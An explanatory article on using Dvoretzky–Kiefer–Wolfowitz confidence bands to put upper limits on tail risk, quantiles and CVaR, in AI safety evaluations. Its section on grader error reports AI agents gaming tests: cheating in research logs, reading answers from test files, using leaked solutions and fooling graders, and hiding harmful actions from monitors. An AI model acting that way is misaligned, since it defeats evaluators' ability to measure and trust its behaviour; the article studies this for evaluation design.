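# DKW confidence bands for tail risk in AI evaluation: what they guarantee and what they do not

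## Scores, distributions and the worst outcomes

A Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) confidence band is a margin of error around a whole distribution of results, rather than around a single number such as an average. It is relevant to AI evaluation because an evaluator can test a system on only a limited number of conversations, but wants an upper limit on how bad the system's worst behavior is and wants to know how often such a limit will be wrong.

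A score is a number that a grader, human or automatic, gives to one output or one whole conversation, with higher numbers for worse results (more harm, or more dangerous capability). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate answers to harmful requests at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. No answer can score above 1 on that scale, however bad it is. Other scores have no natural maximum. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studied replies that run on far too long and waste computing power, and scored each reply by its number of tokens, or word fragments.

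### Why an average is not enough

Suppose an evaluator independently samples 10,000 conversations and grades each one from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst. Of these, 9,700 score 0, 200 score 0.2, 80 score 0.5 and 20 score 0.9, so the average is 0.0098. A system that scored 0.0098 in every conversation would have the same average, but it would cause little concern because it never gave a response close to the worst on the scale, as the first system did in 20 conversations.

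Real models show a milder version of this. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave eleven language models 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three models grade the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliable claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on average, 0.449 against 0.463 on a scale that runs well past 1, where lower is better, but did worse over the worst 5 percent of prompts, 3.782 against 3.499. The differences are small, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that they cannot separate some neighboring models statistically, so the result is weak evidence for preferring either model, but it does show that the order can reverse when the evaluator looks at the worst cases.

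Rare failures also matter because deployed systems handle so many conversations. The expected number of failures in N independent trials is N times the probability of a failure. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has an expected count of 0.1, and about 90 percent of such tests would find no failures. An OpenAI product head put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If each user sent one message a week, which is surely too few, the same failure rate would mean 12,000 failures a week.

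One in 100,000 is also a realistic order of magnitude. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran automatic graders over a filtered subset of real ChatGPT traffic. Across nine categories of content that OpenAI disallows, they measured rates for GPT-5.4 from 3.7 per 100,000 replies (self-harm) to 110.2 (sexual content). For the earlier GPT-5.2, the rate of extremist content was 0.8 per 100,000. The graders can err, so these rates are uncertain. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, roughly 69 percent of independent samples of 10,000 replies would contain no disallowed self-harm content.

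Larger tests help only up to a point. Jones, Tong and colleagues noted in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In an example from Williams and colleagues, even a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

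### From single scores to a distribution

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one prompt has many possible scores. Angell and colleagues tested 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (special wording to get round a model's training). When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it chose tokens at random and they collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. Most of the requests that drew a harmful answer this way had looked safe on a single try, though part of the increase may come from the change in how the models picked tokens.

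The cumulative distribution function (CDF), written F, fully describes such behavior. For any value x, F(x) is the probability that a score is at most x. If F(0.2) = 0.99, then 99 percent of conversations score 0.2 or less and 1 percent score more. An evaluator doesn't know F but can compute the empirical CDF from a sample of n scores. For each x, the empirical CDF is the share of those scores that are at most x. In the example, its graph is a staircase with four steps.

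| Score | Conversations | Share of sample | Empirical CDF at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,700 | 97% | 0.970 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 2% | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.8% | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.000 |

The function is flat between steps. At x = 0.4, for instance, it is still 0.990, because no conversation scored between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Quantiles and CVaR

This field relies mostly on two summaries of the worst outcomes in a distribution. Both need a tail fraction, α, which is the share of worst outcomes under study. The quantile, known in finance as value at risk, is the score that all but the worst α of outcomes stay at or below. Because scores can tie, it needs a precise definition. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025), a paper on random simulation of formal models, defines the t-quantile as the smallest value v for which the probability of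 a result at or below v is at least t. For the worst 1 percent, t is 0.99. The empirical CDF in the table first reaches 0.99 at a score of 0.2, so the 99 percent quantile is 0.2. The 95 percent quantile is 0, because 97 percent of the conversations score 0.

A quantile marks where the tail begins but doesn't show how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If all hundred conversations above 0.2 had scored 1.0, the 99 percent quantile would still be 0.2. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes those scores into account by averaging the worst α share of outcomes. To estimate it from a sample, the evaluator sorts the scores and averages the worst α share.

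| Worst share | Conversations | What they scored | Sum of scores | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 20 at 0.9, 80 at 0.5, 200 at 0.2, 200 at 0 | 98 | 0.196 |
| 2% | 200 | 20 at 0.9, 80 at 0.5, 100 at 0.2 | 78 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 at 0.9, 80 at 0.5 | 58 | 0.58 |

In the 2 percent row only half of the conversations that scored 0.2 belong to the tail, and a formula has to allow for that. Budde and colleagues give one for the lowest results. Turned round for scores where high is bad, it reads

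CVaR = (1/α) × [P × m + (α − P) × q]

Here q is the quantile, P is the probability of a score strictly above q, and m is the average of the scores above q. For the worst 2 percent, q = 0.2, P = 0.01 and m = 0.58. The bracket is then 0.0058 + 0.002 = 0.0078, and dividing by 0.02 gives 0.39 again.

Abhishek and colleagues compute CVaR differently, averaging every score at or above the quantile, including all ties. The two methods agree closely when scores rarely tie, but they differ in the example. For the worst 1 percent, averaging everything at or above 0.2 gives 0.327, while the tie-splitting formula gives 0.58. For the worst 5 percent, the quantile is 0, so their method averages every conversation and gives the overall mean of 0.0098. Labels also vary, and CVaR95 in *SHARP* means the worst 5 percent. Comparing CVaR figures from different papers therefore requires checking how each paper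 handles ties and what its label means.

### What the sample must be like

Drawing a conclusion about the system from 10,000 conversations requires an assumption about how the evaluator obtained them. The usual assumption is that the scores are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no score affects another and every score comes from the same distribution. If 1 conversation in 100 fails and the scores are independent, two particular conversations both fail with probability 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator repeats troublesome prompts, a second failure may follow the first most of the time, and 10,000 scores then contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones would. The scores are not identically distributed if, for example, the developer patches the model midway. If the failure rate is 1 percent in the first 5,000 conversations and 0.1 percent in the rest,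 the expected rate in the pooled sample is 0.55 percent, which is not the failure rate of either version.

An evaluator can avoid assuming a shape for F by using a distribution-free method, which is valid whatever that shape is. A wrong assumption can badly understate the tail. The 10,000 example scores have an average of 0.0098 and a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 0.066. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation has a 99.9 percent quantile near 0.21, while the sample's is 0.9. Under the same curve, a score of 0.9 or more has a probability below one in 10^40, but the sample contains twenty of them. Harm scores tend to look like this example, with most at zero and a few far above it, so a bell curve fits them poorly. A better-chosen curve might fit, but data are scarcest in the far tail, so its fit there would mostly be assumed.

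### What 95 percent confidence means

A sample can look better than the population by chance, so no method based on sampling can guarantee an upper limit that is both always correct and useful. The guarantee therefore has an error probability, δ, and a confidence level of 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the confidence level is 95 percent.

Budde and colleagues explain the guarantee in terms of repetition. If an evaluator repeats the whole procedure many times with fresh samples, on average at most a share δ of the resulting intervals will miss the true value. Suppose δ is 0.05, and 1,000 evaluators each draw their own 10,000 conversations from the same system and compute an upper limit on CVaR by the same valid method. The limits will differ because the samples do. On average, at most 50 of them will be below the true CVaR. An evaluator with one of these limits cannot tell from the sample alone whether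 it is too low.

The 95 percent describes the procedure over repeated samples, not the probability that this model is safe. A limit can be valid and still be alarmingly high, so "with 95 percent confidence, CVaR is at most 0.9" does not show that a model is safe. Even when the limit is low, the probability that this model is acceptable depends on how common bad models were to begin with, which the sample does not show.

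Suppose a regulator clears a model whenever its upper limit on CVaR falls below a threshold. Of 100 candidate models, 80 are bad, with a true CVaR above the threshold, and 20 are good, with a true CVaR below it. The procedure errs on 5 percent of the bad models, so the regulator wrongly clears 4 of them. Suppose it also clears 10 of the good models, because the other 10 have limits that are valid but too high to pass. Then 4 of the 14 cleared models, or 29 percent, should not have been cleared, even though the procedure met its 5 percent guarantee. To state the probability that a particular cleared model is bad, the regulator would have to add an assumption about the pool it came from, and people may reasonably disagree about that assumption.

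### The gap between the sample and the system

The figures 0.2 for the 99 percent quantile and 0.196, 0.39 and 0.58 for CVaR describe these 10,000 conversations and are not corrected for sampling error. Another sample from the same system would give different ones. If the true rate of 0.9-scores is 20 in 10,000, one sample might easily contain 12 of them and the next 28. With 30 conversations scoring 0.9, and still 80 scoring 0.5, the CVaR for the worst 1 percent would have been 0.62.

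The quantile is less stable than that. Exactly 99 percent of the sample scores 0.2 or less, so if one of those conversations had scored 0.5 instead, the 99 percent quantile would have jumped from 0.2 to 0.5. Budde and colleagues note that quantiles in general can jump after a tiny change in the distribution.

No conversation in the sample scored 1, the maximum. If the true probability of such a conversation were 1 in 10,000, a sample of this size would contain none 37 percent of the time. The evaluator has the empirical distribution in the table but does not know the shape of F, and needs to find out how far the true 99 percent quantile could exceed 0.2 and how far the true average of the worst 1 percent could exceed 0.58.

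## The DKW inequality and how to draw the band

How far the true 99 percent quantile or the true CVaR could exceed the sample's figure depends on how far F can be from the empirical CDF, written Fn for a sample of n scores. The gap between the two varies from score to score. The DKW inequality limits the largest gap anywhere on the scale. For n i.i.d. scores and any ε above 0,

P( sup |Fn(x) − F(x)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

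Here sup (supremum) is, in effect, the largest value over all x. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is 2 exp(−8), or about 0.00067. So at most about 7 in 10,000 samples of this size would give an empirical CDF that differs from the true CDF by more than 2 percentage points at some score.

This is the two-sided form, which counts gaps in both directions. The one-sided form counts only the places where Fn is above F, meaning that the sample contains too few high scores and makes the system look better than it is:

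P( sup (Fn(x) − F(x)) > ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The one-sided bound does not have the factor of 2. Massart (1990) proved both forms in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, the one-sided form on the condition that its right-hand side is at most 1/2. An error probability of 0.05 meets this condition.

### Solving for the half-width

An evaluator normally starts from an error probability δ and wants the half-width ε that goes with it. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(1/δ), so

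one-sided: ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

two-sided: ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

| Sample size n | One-sided, δ = 0.05 | Two-sided, δ = 0.05 | One-sided, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.0429 | 0.0588 |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.0136 | 0.0186 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0043 | 0.0059 |

Halving ε takes four times as many conversations. With the number of conversations fixed, cutting the error probability by a factor of 50, from 0.05 to 0.001, widens the band by only 52 percent.

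Many papers write the inequality in terms of λ = ε√n, which makes the bound exp(−2λ²), with no n in the exponent. The two versions are easy to confuse. Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Statistic Revisited*, omit the n from the bound for a gap of ε, and a band computed from that formula would not narrow as the sample grows.

To draw the two-sided band, the evaluator shifts the whole staircase of the empirical CDF up by ε and down by ε, and cuts off whatever goes above 1 or below 0. For the one-sided band only the downward shift is needed. With the 10,000 example conversations and δ = 0.05, the lower edge looks like this:

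| Score x | Empirical CDF | Lower edge | Share of sample above x | Upper limit on true share above x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | 0.9578 | 3% | 4.22% |
| 0.2 | 0.990 | 0.9778 | 1% | 2.22% |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.9858 | 0.2% | 1.42% |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.9878 | 0% | 1.22% |

The last column means that the true distribution of harm scores can have at most ε more probability above any threshold than the sample has. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the equivalent reading for rewards, where low values are the bad ones. Here ε is 1.22 percentage points at every threshold. That is less than half of the 3 percent of conversations that scored above 0, but six times the 0.2 percent that scored above 0.5, so the band is weak in the tail.

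### Why the lower edge is enough

The probability of a score above x is 1 − F(x), so a lower F(x) means more bad outcomes. To put an upper limit on harm, an evaluator must rule out an F far below the empirical CDF. If F is far above it, the system is safer than it appeared in the sample, and the limit is still correct but higher than necessary.

The same reasoning applies to quantiles and CVaR. Call the lower edge G, and suppose F(x) is at least G(x) at every x. Then F reaches 0.99 at the same score as G or at a lower one, so the true 99 percent quantile is no higher than the one read off G. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles in the worst α share, so it can't be higher under F than under G. Budde and colleagues describe this as stochastic dominance, meaning that a variable with the lower CDF tends to yield larger values, and its quantiles and CVaR are at least as large. *Quantile Risk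 Control* (2022), which deals with the losses of machine-learning predictors, extends the rule to every risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles, under the heading "CDF Lower Bounds are Risk Upper Bounds".

At δ = 0.05, the two-sided half-width is 11 percent larger than the one-sided half-width, and an evaluator would need 23 percent more conversations to bring it down to the same size. The evaluator can use the smaller one-sided half-width only if they make no claim from the upper edge. If they use it for both edges, the chance that at least one edge fails could be as high as 0.10.

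### Why the shape of F does not matter

Neither formula for ε contains F, so an evaluator gets the same half-width for a system that is almost always harmless as for one whose scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proof in MIT's lecture notes *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012) explains why for a continuous F, meaning that no single score has a positive probability.

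1. Replace each score X by F(X), its rank among all the outcomes the system could produce. A conversation that scores exactly at the 99 percent quantile gets the number 0.99. The evaluator can't carry out this step, because F is unknown, but the argument needs only that the numbers exist.
2. These ranks are uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that F(X) is at most 0.3 is 0.3, because this happens exactly when the outcome is among the lowest-scoring 30 percent, and the same is true of any other number.
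3. A score is at most x exactly when its rank is at most F(x), apart from cases with probability zero. The share of scores at or below x is therefore the share of ranks at or below F(x). Writing u for F(x), the gap between the empirical and the true CDF at x equals the gap between the share of ranks at or below u and u itself.
4. As x moves along the scale, u takes every value between 0 and 1. The largest gap for the scores is thus the largest gap for n uniform random numbers.

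For any continuous score distribution, the evaluator only needs to know how unevenly n uniform random numbers can fall between 0 and 1. Stretching or squeezing the score axis can make any such distribution uniform. This moves both curves sideways without changing their heights, and the inequality concerns only heights.

Harm scores are often not continuous. The graders in the study by Angell and colleagues could give only five different scores, and 97 percent of the example conversations score exactly 0. The ranks are then no longer uniform, so step 2 fails, and F(x) skips most values between 0 and 1, so step 4 fails as well. The lecture notes instead construct each score from a uniform random number U, letting X be the smallest score x for which F(x) is at least U. Then X has exactly the distribution F, and X is at most x exactly when U is at most F(x), so step 3 still holds. The gap at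 each score is still a gap for uniform numbers, but u now takes only the few values that F takes, so the largest gap can't exceed the largest gap over all u between 0 and 1. Ties therefore make the band conservative, meaning that it contains F with at least the stated probability.

The DKW band is conservative for pass-or-fail scores. Suppose a system fails half of 10,000 independent tests on average, with a pass scored 0 and a fail scored 1. Between those scores F equals 0.5, so the band's lower edge can rise above F only if more than 51.22 percent of the sample passes. The standard deviation of that share is 0.5 percentage points, so the probability of so large a deviation is about 0.7 percent, compared with the 5 percent the evaluator allowed for. The band is wider than it needs to be because it allows for deviations at every level of F between 0 and 1, and here F takes only the level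 0.5.

### From 1956 to a short proof

Glivenko and Cantelli showed in 1933 that the largest gap between the empirical CDF and F shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Their result gives no rate, so it can't be used to calculate the band's half-width for 10,000 conversations. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956) supplied the rate in *Asymptotic Minimax Character of the Sample Distribution Function*. They proved the inequality as a lemma for showing that, for large samples, the empirical CDF is about as good as any estimator of F can be in the worst case, but they remarked that it "seems to be of interest per se".

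Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the bound C exp(−2nε²) without specifying the constant C, but calculating the width of a band requires a value for it. If C had been 100, the one-sided half-width for 10,000 conversations would have been 0.0195 instead of 0.0122. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured in 1958 that C = 1 was enough for the one-sided form. Several authors improved the bound over the following decades, and Massart proved the conjecture in 1990 for error probabilities up to 1/2. The constant 2 in the two-sided form follows because, for uniform numbers, an excess of a given size above the true CDF is as likely as an equal shortfall below it, and the chance that at least one occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

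Massart's proof starts from an exact formula for the probability that the gap first reaches a given size at a given point. It compares each term with the corresponding probability for a Brownian bridge, a continuous random curve fixed at zero at both ends. The gap, multiplied by √n, resembles this curve in large samples, and the probability that the curve ever rises above λ is exactly exp(−2λ²). For samples of 38 or fewer observations, Massart needed a computer calculation. Dudley (2011), in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant*, checked the proof line by line and found an error in the published argument that a certain function always increases. Dudley's computed values and a plot by Massart both indicated that the function does increase, but in September 2011 neither had a rigorous proof.

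The inequality no longer depends on that step. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proved it by a different route, which resembles a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Imagine lowering the threshold x gradually from the top of the scale and counting how many of the n scores are still at or below it. For a fixed positive number λ (no longer ε√n), Reeve defines a fortune at each threshold:

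M(x) = (1 + λ/F(x))^(n Fn(x)) / (1 + λ)^n

At the top of the scale both CDFs equal 1, so the fortune starts at 1. As the threshold falls, each score still below it has a known chance, which depends only on F, of ending up above it. The formula balances these chances so that the expected fortune stays at 1. The fortune also can't be negative, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A higher chance would make the expected fortune more than 1. The fortune therefore stays below 20 at every threshold with probability at least 0.95.

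A fortune below 20 means that Fn(x) can't be far above F(x). For example, with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.025, the fortune reaches about 20 at a threshold where the true CDF is 0.5 and the empirical one is 0.5122, a gap of 0.0122, which is the half-width in the table. Reeve then chooses λ, before any data arrive, to minimize the largest gap compatible with a fortune below 1/δ, and shows that this gap never exceeds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

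Reeve's version of the one-sided inequality has no restriction on δ. Few evaluators would want an error probability above 1/2, but the extension is useful in other proofs. A bound in *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026), for samples that are independent but not identically distributed, requires the inequality to hold for every δ, and Reeve's result halved the bound's error probability.

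### How much the inequality wastes

For continuous scores, the DKW inequality is almost exact, so the band is not much wider than necessary. At δ = 0.05 the two-sided half-width is √(ln(40)/2) divided by √n, or 1.3581/√n. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether a sample came from a specified distribution, uses the same largest gap, and statisticians worked out the gap's large-sample behavior without using an inequality. MIT's *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Tests* (2015) gives the test's 95 percent value as 1.3581/√n, which matches the DKW half-width to four decimal places.

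The reason for the match is visible in the formula for the large-sample probability, where λ again stands for ε√n:

2 exp(−2λ²) − 2 exp(−8λ²) + 2 exp(−18λ²) − …

The DKW bound is the first term of Kolmogorov's series for the limiting probability. When that term is 0.05, the next one is less than 0.000001. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-Sample Case*, give the exact limit as 0.04999922.

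The DKW bound is slightly looser for finite samples. The 2015 MIT notes recommend 1.358/√n − 0.144/n as a closer approximation to the exact two-sided value. For 1,000 scores, this gives 0.0428, compared with 0.0429 from DKW. Cui and colleagues also give an exact formula for the one-sided probability when F is continuous. An evaluator could solve it numerically for ε, but the gain at these sample sizes would rarely be worth the effort.

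So a better constant would not help, and Massart showed that none exists. Any substantial improvement has to come from changing the band's shape. DKW allows the same error at every height of the CDF, while *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) describes bands of varying width that can be much narrower at both ends.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the data

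Suppose an evaluator computes separate 95 percent limits on the share of conversations above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on, using a method that is valid for one threshold at a time. Each limit is wrong in up to 5 percent of samples, but not always in the same samples, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be well above 5 percent. An evaluator who reports the most reassuring limit is also more likely than usual to pick one that is wrong. The standard remedy is to divide δ among the thresholds, which the evaluator must list in advance. For 20 thresholds and 10,000 conversations, this widens the margin from Hoeffding's inequality from 0.0122 to 0.0173.

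A DKW band needs no such list, because the inequality applies to the largest gap over all thresholds. In at least 95 percent of samples, the lower edge is at or below F everywhere, so the bound holds whichever threshold the evaluator picks and for whatever reason. In the example, the evaluator might notice after grading that no conversation scored between 0.5 and 0.9, and decide to report on 0.7. The lower edge there is 0.9858, so at most 1.42 percent of all conversations score above 0.7. If a regulator then asks about 0.2, the bound is 2.22 percent, and the evaluator can report both bounds together at the original confidence level.

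This freedom does not widen the margin compared with Hoeffding's inequality for a single threshold fixed in advance, which has the same bound, exp(−2nε²). The margin is still wider than an exact calculation would give for a single threshold. With 10,000 conversations and half of all outcomes above the threshold, an exact 95 percent margin would be about 0.0082 rather than 0.0122.

The evaluator can also choose the summary after drawing the band. Budde and colleagues point out that their limits on means, quantiles and CVaR all hold whenever the band contains F, so an evaluator can report several of them "without splitting the confidence budget", such as CVaR for the worst 5, 2 and 1 percent. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) uses the same principle to estimate how a new decision rule would perform from data collected under an old one. It derives limits for a whole set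 of risk measures from a single error bound on the CDF, with no loss of confidence. However, the limits can also fail together. If the band misses F, as it may in up to 5 percent of samples, several of the reported figures may be too low at once, so their agreement with each other is no evidence that the sample was a good one.

A DKW band covers every quantile at once, so it is wider than necessary for someone who needs only one risk measure. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) considers using DKW to put upper limits on all the quantiles of a language model's scores, and criticizes it for this reason and for being too conservative near the ends of the distribution. The criticism is fair when a developer has fixed the measure beforehand, but it has less force when a regulator, a customer and the developer may each ask about a different part of the tail.

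The evaluator can also change the spacing of the scale after seeing the results. If they decide that a score of 0.9 is ten times as bad as a score of 0.5, the band remains valid because the new numbers keep the conversations in the same order. Regrading the conversations with a new rubric, or dropping prompts that now seem unfair, can change the order or the set of outcomes. The scores then come from a different F, and if the evaluator made the change because of the results, drawing a new band around the new scores does not restore the guarantee.

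## Choosing the score, the trial unit and the sample

F describes the test procedure as well as the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about harm rates. A measured rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and the evaluator chooses all of these except the model.

Even if the evaluator settles all of this in writing before the first test, the DKW inequality may not apply, because some ordinary plans produce scores that are not i.i.d. Where it does apply, the band describes scores, which may be a poor guide to harm.

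### What the grader misses

In the running example, the band implies that if the same grader scored every conversation the system could produce, it would put at most 1.42 percent of them above 0.5. Suppose the model sometimes gives dangerous chemistry advice in a shorthand that the grader doesn't recognize, and the grader scores those answers 0. They are then counted among the 97 percent of conversations treated as harmless. Testing more conversations makes the band narrower but doesn't correct this error, because the band still describes the distribution of the grader's scores.

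An evaluator can split the problem in two:

P(severe) ≤ P(score > 0.5) + P(severe and score ≤ 0.5)

The DKW band limits only the first term on the right. The second term is the share of all outputs that are severe but missed by the grader, and the evaluator needs a better grader, usually a human expert, to estimate it. Suppose an expert reads 500 conversations picked at random from those that scored 0.5 or less and finds none of them severe. The exact 95 percent upper limit on the share of such conversations that are severe is then 0.6 percent. Adding this to 1.42 percent gives a combined limit of about 2.0 percent, with an error probability of up to 0.10 because either limit can fail. To lower the limit on the second term to 0.1 percent, the expert would have to read about 3,000 conversations and still find none severe. When harms are rare, expert time can easily become the main constraint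 on what an evaluator can show.

Graders of AI agents miss a lot. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had a language model read agents' full reasoning and actions and flag cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases people had found by hand, but still treats the resulting rates as lower-bound estimates. A DKW band around such scores would give an upper limit on how much cheating the monitor catches, and the true amount could be well above that limit.

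Long records are especially hard to grade. Meta's HackBench tests whether language models can find cheating in the logs of AI agents that do research. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that it contains 169 logs, 41 with cheating that occurred naturally and 128 with cheating that the researchers inserted. A log has 264 commands on average, and typically only one of them is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 for identifying the cheating commands. F1 is high only if a model flags most of the cheats and few innocent commands. Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and every other model scored below 53. A grader that only has to decide whether a log contains any cheating has an easier job, so it probably makes fewer errors than these scores suggest.

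Some of the models in that test flagged many normal commands, while others missed many cheats. Misses are the dangerous error for an upper limit on harm, because they can make it too low. False alarms make the limit higher than necessary, but it remains valid. The same is true when an agent cheats on a test of a dangerous capability. Every honest solution is also a pass, so an upper limit on the pass rate is still an upper limit on the rate of honest solutions, though a loose one. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. In the other passes they had, for example, looked up published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also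 found leaked solutions and tricks that fooled the grader in its own agent tests. If an agent instead hides harmful actions from the grader, the limit may be too low.

A stricter grader, one that flags borderline outputs, misses less misconduct but raises more false alarms, which is usually acceptable for someone who wants an upper limit. Another approach is to design the tasks so that misconduct is easy to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants exploits in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This largely removes grading error for the planted exploits, but the score excludes any others an agent may find.

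### Calibrating machine scores to human ones

Human ratings are expensive, so an evaluator would like to use a small number of them to correct a large number of machine scores. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen and three coauthors use machine scores to filter a model's responses and human ratings to decide how strict the filter must be. Their procedure has four steps:

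1. For each of n prompts, the model writes several responses. Human raters and the machine both score all of them.
2. For a given cutoff, the evaluator discards every response with a machine score above it and records the worst human rating among the rest. If nothing is left, the model declines to answer, which counts as 0. Each prompt thus gets a single number.
3. From these n numbers the evaluator computes an upper confidence limit on CVaR. Raising the cutoff lets more responses through, so the true CVaR can only rise or stay the same.
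4. The evaluator starts from the strictest cutoff and raises it for as long as the limit stays at or below a target. In use, the system keeps generating responses until one has a low enough machine score.

The limit in step 3 comes from human ratings, so the guarantee does not require the machine scores to be accurate. If the scores are nearly useless, the procedure sets a very strict cutoff, and the system has to discard many responses or refuse to answer.

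The team tested this on 10,000 prompts from a public collection for studying toxic text. Llama 2 7B, an older open model, wrote 40 responses to each prompt, and filters for quality and variety reduced these to at most 32. The team used a random 60 percent of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the other 40 percent to check it. The targets for CVaR, taken over the worst 50, 25 or 10 percent of prompts, ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. The team compared three ways of computing the limit in step 3: a DKW band, a band that is tighter at the ends of the distribution, and a normal approximation made for the chosen risk measure.

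All three versions kept the CVaR of the held-out prompts at or below the target. The normal approximation came closest to the target and so wasted the fewest responses. The DKW version was the most conservative, and its disadvantage grew as the tail fraction shrank. The system also had to generate fewer responses when the machine grader's scores correlated more strongly with the human ratings. The three graders used had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with those ratings.

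In this experiment, however, Detoxify, a model that scores toxicity, stood in for the human raters, and the machine graders were copies of it retrained on skewed data. Real raters disagree with each other and drift over time, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method works under those conditions. The three limits also have different guarantees. The normal approximation reaches its 95 percent coverage only as the sample grows, while the DKW version is valid at any sample size. I expect the approximation to be least reliable with few human ratings and a small tail fraction, which is also where its advantage in the experiment was largest.

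The team recorded one number per prompt, which made the prompt its trial unit, the thing that the evaluator independently repeats. The sample size n is the number of prompts with human ratings, not the number of responses, which could be as high as 192,000. With 6,000 such prompts, the two-sided DKW half-width is 0.0175, and scoring a million more responses by machine would not reduce it.

### What counts as one trial

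Suppose an evaluator can collect 10,000 responses and draw prompts at random from a large pool. They could collect one response to each of 10,000 prompts or ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They may prefer the second plan when good prompts are scarce. Both plans estimate the same F, the distribution of scores for a random response to a random prompt, but not equally well.

The difference is greatest if the model gets the same score every time it answers a given prompt. Ten responses per prompt are then ten copies of one observation, so the evaluator effectively has 1,000 scores. Entering n = 10,000 in the DKW formula gives a half-width of 0.0122, but the correct half-width for 1,000 scores is 0.0387. For continuous scores, the narrower band would fail in nearly three samples out of four, despite the reported 95 percent confidence.

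Real models fall somewhere between perfect repetition and independence. Survey statisticians describe such cases with the correlation ρ between two results from the same group, here two responses to the same prompt. If each score has variance σ², the average of m responses to one prompt has variance

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be for independent scores. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3 it is 3.7, so 10,000 responses contain about as much information about the average as 2,700 independent ones. Putting 2,700 into the DKW formula gives a half-width of about 0.0235.

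That figure is a useful rough guide for planning, but it has no 95 percent guarantee, because the design effect concerns the variance of an average, not the largest gap between two CDFs. The evaluator also has to estimate ρ, which can be quite different in the tail. Suppose mild problems depend only partly on the prompt, giving ρ = 0.3 for the scores as a whole, but 5 prompts in 1,000 produce a severe output every time and the rest never do. For severe outputs, ρ is then 1 and the design effect is 10. An estimate of ρ that mostly reflects mild scores would miss this.

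A design effect near 4 is plausible in practice. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of repeated attempts at coding problems. They found that the usual interval, which treats all attempts as independent, was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting success on new problems. Variance scales with the square of the width, so the interval understated the variance by a factor of about four.

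The simplest valid plan is to sample one response per prompt. With 1,000 prompts the half-width is 0.0387, and the evaluator doesn't need to generate the other 9,000 responses. An evaluator who already has ten responses per prompt can instead keep the worst of each ten. The half-width is still 0.0387, but F is now the distribution of the worst score in ten tries, which may be more relevant if users can regenerate a response. The worst of ten responses scores at least as high as a random one, so the resulting upper limits also hold for single responses.

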